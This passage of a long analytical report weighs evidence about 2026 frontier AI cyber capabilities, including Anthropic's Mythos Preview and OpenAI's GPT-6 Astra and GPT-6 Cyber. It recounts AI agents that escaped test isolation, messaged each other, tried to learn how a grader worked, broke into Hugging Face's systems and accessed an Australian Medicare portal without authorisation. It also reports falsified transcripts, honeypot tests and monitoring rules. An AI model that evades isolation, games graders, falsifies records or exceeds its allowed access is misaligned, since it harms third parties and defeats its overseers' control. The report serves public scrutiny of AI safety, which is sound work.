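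A different objection was that much cheaper models could do the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small models that anyone can download or use cheaply. All eight models he tested detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered part of it, while a third classified the code as secure.

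Fort's tests gave the models the relevant function, whereas Mythos Preview had to work out where to look in an operating system's vast codebase. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had already argued that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way as his tests, and Anthropic's harness did rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws. But it ranked whole files, while in Fort's tests a person who already knew the answer chose the function and sometimes added a hint.

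The perfect score on FreeBSD also means little by itself, because a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired code three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He had not let the models run code or asked them to build a working exploit, and he did not deny that Mythos Preview was very capable. He also founded AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws and benefits if customers believe that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at discovering zero-days, though not at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded part of Fort's point by reporting that they found serious flaws almost everywhere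 they looked with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model.

Withholding a model can also be good marketing, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is telling customers how powerful it is. Anthropic introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies through Glasswing, and planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. The leaked files also described a retreat where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. The draft post had described the model as expensive to run, which would have been a reason to limit access even if the model had been harmless.

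Anthropic's actions also give reason to take the safety explanation seriously. The company gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, and when it released a model of the same class, it blocked the functions it had warned about. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) treats withholding the model as "evidence of seriousness". It objects, however, that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that about fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community.

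Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to withhold the model was "largely" due to the model's cyber abilities, which leaves room for other reasons. Outsiders cannot determine how much each reason counted, but they can judge the technical claims without knowing. A warning can be true even if the company profits from it, but the commercial motive is a good reason to demand stronger evidence. The outside results from AISI and ExploitBench are more useful here than arguments about Anthropic's sincerity.

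### A large jump in exploits and an unclear one in discovery

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the most careful attempt to weigh the public evidence. It separates discovering flaws from developing exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic had announced together. An attacker needs both, but a defender can do a great deal with discovery alone.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

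Epoch also explained why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some early comparisons used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners had received the stronger version. Other comparisons relied on saturated benchmarks. A sceptic could therefore have read the published scores correctly and still underestimated the model Anthropic had announced.

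Epoch counted the high-severity and critical security flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month, and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that new models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free credits from Anthropic, so they were not neutral judges.

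Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time as the model improved, so the number of flaws found does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had started a programme of its own. Companies might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had spent that much on searching.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a partial test of Mythos Preview. They had already run several AI tools over their code, so the easily found flaws were gone. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. The result cannot show how the model would do on neglected code, because curl is a single program and one of the most heavily checked in the world. It does suggest that earlier tools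 could find most of what Mythos Preview would have found in curl.

Epoch thought the practical advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers time. That matters because Anthropic has tens of thousands of candidates and a limited number of people to review them.

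A direct comparison would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came closest with an internal benchmark in which each model got one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Mythos Preview caused 595 and also took full control of ten fully updated programs. This is evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs when both models get the same number of runs. But it costs several times as much, as Fort pointed out, so a defender with a fixed budget could run Opus 4.6 many more times.

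## The cyber evaluation that reached Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment without being asked to, then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos Preview also broke out of an isolated computer, but a simulated user had asked it to.

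### An attempt to cheat on a test

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work through many steps. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. From 8 July, some of them got around these controls to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

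The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

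If that grader accepted answers that agents had obtained by cheating, the scores from these runs would have overstated the models' skill even if no agent had left the test environment. By September, when OpenAI reported Astra's ExploitGym results, it was using an AI judge to reject shortcuts.

OpenAI first said that the agents had been looking for test solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) differed slightly, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

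The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the public account of what the company missed comes from OpenAI. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

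### Who noticed and who spoke first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, and was the first to tell the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | No |
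| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It resumes cyber tests on 7 July | No |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent, which it had detected earlier that week | Yes |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | No |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | No |
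| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | No |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Yes |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline | Yes |
| 28 July | OpenAI corrects its description of the main model and reports that agents used accounts on four other services | Yes |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives further details at Black Hat, a security conference | Yes |
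| 7 August | OpenAI states that Astra was not involved | Yes |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports | Yes |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model had powered the attack and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI inquired the next day as a possible victim. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

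OpenAI published its admission only a day later, with the investigation far from finished, but the post gave the company too much credit. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report later showed that the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity in OpenAI's own systems, and that nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI.

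OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In August it conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen signs of this in May.

Hugging Face also revised its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company corrected the stated duration of the attack and its description of the datasets. On 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's runs, and it weakened its wording about the agents' search for an answer key.

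OpenAI's most important correction was to its description of the models involved. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which readers could reasonably take to be its next product. A week later the company said the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. In August it added that this prototype had driven most of the attack and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

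OpenAI first ruled out Astra by name in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the post in which it warned that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. The technical report does not contradict this, but it adds that on 19 July, in a separate test, another internal model from Astra's family used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's.

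### The training pause and stricter isolation

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July. It also paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed on a smaller scale under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

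On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they would act as intended. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused. The company said its new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but *Path to Astra* does not describe any evidence gathered in those two days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

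The new rules require high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. These tests can no longer reach the open internet, directly or through another service, though some may use a restricted service that supplies stored web content. OpenAI also requires automated monitors to read a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

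OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so it is a weak test of them. The response to alerts was also a problem, because the tests continued or soon resumed after staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The 30-minute rule addresses that problem more directly than better monitors do.

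Safeguards, by contrast, hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face therefore used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access.

### Tests of staying within the assigned task

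After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

Both models ran without active cyber safeguards and were instructed to develop exploits, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves for ordinary customers. OpenAI also found in a related test that using the harness from its commercial products, meaning their instructions and tools, could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

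OpenAI has not explained what GPT-5.6 Sol did in the other 44% of runs. It might have solved the task, given up or cheated in a way that did not involve a honeypot. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, but OpenAI has not said how many, or how the remaining runs ended. This matters because many of the tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI says it wants models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible. A model that keeps trying until its budget runs out would get the same perfect score as one that stops.

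*Path to Astra* also omits the number of runs, which makes a result of zero hard to interpret. If a model makes no attempt in 50 independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With no attempts in 1,000 runs, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber tried to reach off-limits targets in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for its comparison model, a rate almost 80 times as high. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs, which makes it easier to interpret than Astra's zero. The comparison model's rate is only about a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 56%, so the two sets of figures should not be read as one ranking. As with Astra, the model may not have completed its task or stopped safely in the remaining runs, and OpenAI has not broken them down.

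Astra's result is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the behaviour it had seen in July, but weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations, because OpenAI designed the test around a known failure and had also focused Astra's training on respecting restrictions. In a second test, less closely tied to the incident, OpenAI gave Astra office tasks in which an automated reviewer had just refused permission for an action. Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

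### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident found an earlier case. On 18 June, one of its agents had reached non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this more specifically as an internal evaluation in which models were looking for answers about Australia.

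By OpenAI's account, the agent was under evaluation, but it was researching the cost of public healthcare rather than taking a cyber test. In one respect this is more troubling than the ExploitGym case, because nobody had told the agent to exploit anything. Honeypots built from ExploitGym tasks cannot measure how often a model would overstep during ordinary research, although the office test comes closer.

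The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side had evidence that it had reached personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's statement did not mention this, and investigators were still examining it in September. Novaknown reported that Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

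OpenAI told the Australian government by emailing a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Staff read the email the next day, and Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Novaknown, writing before OpenAI's apology, criticised the company for waiting nearly three months. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity only in mid-August, roughly two months after the access. It then waited almost four weeks to tell the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

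In July OpenAI had informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when much less of the investigation was complete. However, Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, whereas the Australian agency did not know anything had happened. Coordinated disclosure can justify waiting to tell the public about a flaw until the system's owner has fixed it, but it does not justify waiting to tell the owner.

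## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: a critical rating announced in stages

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. By contrast, it took almost four weeks to tell an Australian agency that one of its agents had entered the agency's website. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September with restricted cyber functions. On 5 November it gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work.

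### Four announcements in three months

The August announcement contained no test results. OpenAI wrote that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cyber skill, and that experts had also assessed the model. It said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, even during training, and pausing any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, but did not name them.

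OpenAI quoted its two conditions for a Critical rating but did not say which one Astra might meet. The first is exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems, and the second is carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets.

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, so the announcement would have been true even if Astra had later proved weaker. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) dropped the qualification, reporting that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" and that OpenAI was delaying its release. OpenAI's August post contained neither claim.

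The Axios story was about Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving cyber defenders access to its models and tools. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that defenders had little time left to prepare for autonomous attacks. OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers for approved users, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had complained that leading models refused their requests. The new model was rated only High, and three days after the warning about Astra, approved defenders could apply to use it.

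On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and described some of the evidence. It also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by customers in Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI had already restarted its large paused training run on 28 August. It said its new requirements were in place by that date, which would satisfy the framework's rule on halting development, but outsiders learned of the restart and the rating on the same day.

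The release followed two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in Daybreak received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

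In the system card, OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement. It said that each version of the model now had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also reported that Astra legitimately solved its assigned problem in 1.3% of runs in the "honeypot" test that followed the Hugging Face incident, a figure missing from the text of the 1 September post.

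OpenAI disclosed less about the government's part in testing. According to Fortune (2026), Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government, but he declined to explain what that process was.

*OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported the fourth announcement in Fortune on 24 September, six weeks before it came. On 4 November, OpenAI published a research post about flaws that "our cyber model" had found in Linux. The post's summary did not name the model, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) described it as unreleased. OpenAI launched it on 5 November as GPT-6 Cyber, with its own system card.

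The launch made public a second Critical rating and, for the first time, large counts of flaws in named software. OpenAI first offered the model to a select group of approved customers in Daybreak Red and said it would later open it to the rest of the tier.

### From a perfect score to 39%

OpenAI's 1 September post reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. This was the easiest result in the post to quote, but it was the least informative because the benchmark was saturated and possibly contaminated.

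OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 high-severity flaws in Chrome's V8 component that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score must either average several attempts or give credit for partial success.

The newer flaws may be harder, since OpenAI chose only severe ones, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. It is better to compare two models on the same recent flaws. OpenAI reported that Astra gained the ability to run its own code on them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far fewer tokens. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that improvement, because the flaws were so recent. But there were only 20 flaws, so each is worth five percentage points, and a few easy or difficult ones could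 change the score a lot.

During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days. The benchmark was meant to measure only whether a model could exploit already reported flaws, so this was unplanned evidence that Astra could discover new ones. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

The evidence most relevant to the Critical rating came from tests led by experts, who monitored the model without steering its research. In a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

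These results go further than Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview's browser exploits. Anthropic's Firefox test had no sandbox, and Mythos Preview's best ExploitBench results gave control of a single browser tab. But OpenAI did not name the products Astra had attacked, so readers could not compare its account with the maintainers' fixes.

### GPT-6 Cyber's results in Linux and Firefox

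OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws. The agents confirm each suspected flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same harness.

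All 948 were local privilege-escalation flaws. An attacker would need another way into a computer before using one, but such flaws are serious because they let an intruder with access to an ordinary account take full control of it.

The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's developer prices, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. This average is more useful than the $50 Anthropic gave for the run that found its OpenBSD flaw, because it includes the cost of unsuccessful searches. But it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and the time Linux maintainers spend on the reports.

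GPT-6 Cyber's lead looks much smaller on ExploitGym, where it scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. That is about one and a half times as many successes, compared with nearly six times as many in the Linux run.

The ExploitGym comparison uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, a security model, as its baseline, while the Linux comparison uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a general one. The Linux figure therefore combines the gain from a newer generation with any gain from specialised training. The tasks also differ, because ExploitGym supplies the flaw and an input that triggers it, while the Linux system had to find the flaws as well. Advantages multiply when a task has several stages. If a model were 1.8 times as likely to succeed at each of finding, triggering and exploiting a flaw, it would produce almost six times as many exploits.

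Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra better shows what the security training added. noze reports an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for Astra, about six points lower than GPT-6 Cyber's. If both models attempted the same 869 challenges, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 53 more, a modest gain but probably too large to be chance. Astra, the general model, already had most of the ability that OpenAI rates as Critical.

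The Firefox results have the best outside support. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had produced reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and had shown that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Mozilla began adding fixes to Firefox soon after receiving the reports. Bot Mutiny stresses that every figure in the announcement comes from OpenAI, but Mozilla judged the severity, and it has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own product. Bot Mutiny also cites a news report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159.

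A count of flaws found does not include the false alarms that maintainers had to read, so it is hard to judge how much work the model saved Mozilla.

### What Irregular meant by "fully hardened"

The outside tester Irregular also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, sets goals on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

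| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
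| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra found several zero-days in these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful damage to real systems, but that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

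OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's failures seem to contradict OpenAI's rating, because both conditions for Critical involve hardened systems, but they do not disprove those successes. OpenAI may have given the model more time, a better harness or different targets, and a failed search is weak evidence that a system has no exploitable flaw.

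OpenAI's framework uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical but defines neither term, and Irregular's "fully hardened" may be stricter than both. For example, a fully updated browser with its sandbox on could meet OpenAI's standard but not Irregular's.

The Elite result is also uncertain. Irregular set the difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and it predicted poorly for these models, since both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular did not say how many challenges were Elite. If its percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply at most about 30. If there were only ten, a model with a 10% chance of solving each one would still fail all of them about a third of the time.

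Irregular's finding casts more doubt on the word "many" in the first condition. OpenAI described attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. It may have tested others without describing them, but two examples do not establish success across many critical systems.

OpenAI's summary on 1 September was also looser than the definition in its framework. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI wrote that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". A model could fit that description and still need some human intervention. The summary also refers only to "many well-protected systems", while the definition includes "critical systems" and flaws "of all severity levels".

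The public evidence in September therefore gave more support for a Critical rating as a precaution than for the claim that the first condition was literally met. The company had good reason not to wait for complete proof. Its framework ties safeguards to the rating, and treating a Critical model as High could do far more harm than the opposite mistake.

### Zero Energy, three months after the release

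The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published better evidence for the second condition on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from AISI's hardest cyber range so far. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model that OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical.

Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the range on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

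| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

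The small samples are less of a problem here than for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten runs. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and eleven in eleven with a rate as low as 72%, so both models can reliably solve this network. GPT-6 Astra's count excludes unfinished runs, but even if one of those would have failed, its success rate would still be high, at 11 in 12.

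AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The range fits the second condition fairly well, because the models had to find a route through a well-protected network and complete the attack without help. That condition requires hardened targets but, unlike the first, does not require real-world ones, so a simulation can count as evidence.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the attack was easier because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with staff who notice an intruder could cut off an attack that takes 15 hours. Irregular also found that evasion was the one skill in which Astra had barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy shows that good configuration alone did not stop these models, but not how they would fare against people who respond.

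AISI and Irregular tested different things, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict. An attacker trying to break into a company network can look for weaknesses across many machines, accounts and settings, but an attacker trying to break a single hardened product has to find a flaw in that product. Astra could be excellent at the first task and still fail at the second.

AISI began building its harder ranges after its April report on Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy took five months to build, so the range can hardly have been ready before September. The three-month delay therefore does not mean that AISI withheld the result. AISI did have access to Astra before the release. In the system card, OpenAI reports AISI's study of how well overseers can follow the model's written reasoning, and AISI's warning that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

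The delay made the result less useful to outsiders. A company deciding in September how seriously to take OpenAI's rating could not consult AISI's test result, which was published in December. By then, customers had been using Astra for almost three months, and the National Cyber Security Centre was urging organisations to reassess their resilience without delay. The result confirms the rating, but it cannot show that OpenAI had enough evidence when it announced the rating.

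AISI was quicker with GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published its results about two weeks after the launch.

### Scores taken without safeguards

Neither the Zero Energy results nor the Astra results in OpenAI's 1 September post show what an ordinary subscriber can do with Astra. AISI switched off both models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and OpenAI said its results reflected Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration".

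Subscribers use the model with several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers look for signs of misuse. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Another monitor can stop a task if the model appears to be acting without authorisation. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version can do defensive work, while OpenAI restricts the more powerful functions.

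OpenAI has published some evidence on the first layer. On a set of requests designed to get harmful cyber help past the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other layers may still catch the remaining 8.5%, so that figure is not the chance that an attack on the product will succeed. If a classifier caught nine in ten of the requests that got past the model, fewer than 1% of the original requests would get through both. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a request that gets past one may be more likely to get past the next.

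Testing without safeguards is still the right way to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. The unrestricted score matters for misuse by people who get past the safeguards, and for what the model could do if it acted without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Readers may mistake a score of 12 out of 12 for proof that any subscriber could break into a company. They may also see the public version refuse a request and wrongly conclude that OpenAI exaggerated. To estimate the risk from the public product, they would need to know how often determined attackers get past all the layers together, which neither Zero Energy nor ExploitBench measures.

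OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that did not appear to involve cybersecurity. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it intended in the long run. The safeguards make the public version less dangerous than the test results suggest, but also less useful to some defenders.

### The costs and benefits of an early warning

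OpenAI's August warning gave defenders 27 days before Astra's release. Security researchers often allow 90 days for fixing a single flaw, and the warning did not identify any flaw to fix. Defenders also could not expect to repair much in that time, since by November maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

A general warning can still be useful to people who don't know how Astra found the flaws. Companies can install overdue updates, check who has access to their networks or apply for defensive tools, and governments can arrange tests and prepare advice. Three days later, OpenAI gave defenders something practical to do by opening the new Daybreak tiers, though only to users it approved.

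Attackers learned little from the August post. OpenAI published no technical details and had not yet released the model. The post did confirm that a model might be able to attack hardened systems by itself, which could persuade a well-funded group to try building one, but Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview had already suggested that this might be possible.

The Linux post in November was more informative for attackers and competitors because OpenAI discussed the cost of the search, the design of its system and new exploitation techniques. An attacker with a similar model could use the figure of about $1,280 per exploited flaw to estimate what a search might cost. But defenders gained more in return, because OpenAI had generated patches for the flaws and maintainers were already fixing them. Defenders also learned how cheaply an attacker might soon be able to find and exploit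 such flaws.

The August post gave competitors early notice that OpenAI had made a large advance in coding as well as cybersecurity. They could respond by improving their safeguards or by speeding up their releases, but no published evidence shows that any did either because of the post.

OpenAI gained publicity from each announcement. The remark about coding was not needed for a warning about cyberattacks, and it made the post read partly like a product preview. When Astra came out under the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", the Critical rating helped show how powerful the model was. The warning also came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face, when the company had an obvious interest in appearing careful.

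But the rating also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, restrict its most advanced cyber functions and accept that its safeguards would annoy paying customers. A company interested only in attention could have published the benchmark scores without doing any of this. The results from Mozilla and AISI also suggest that the August warning was justified.

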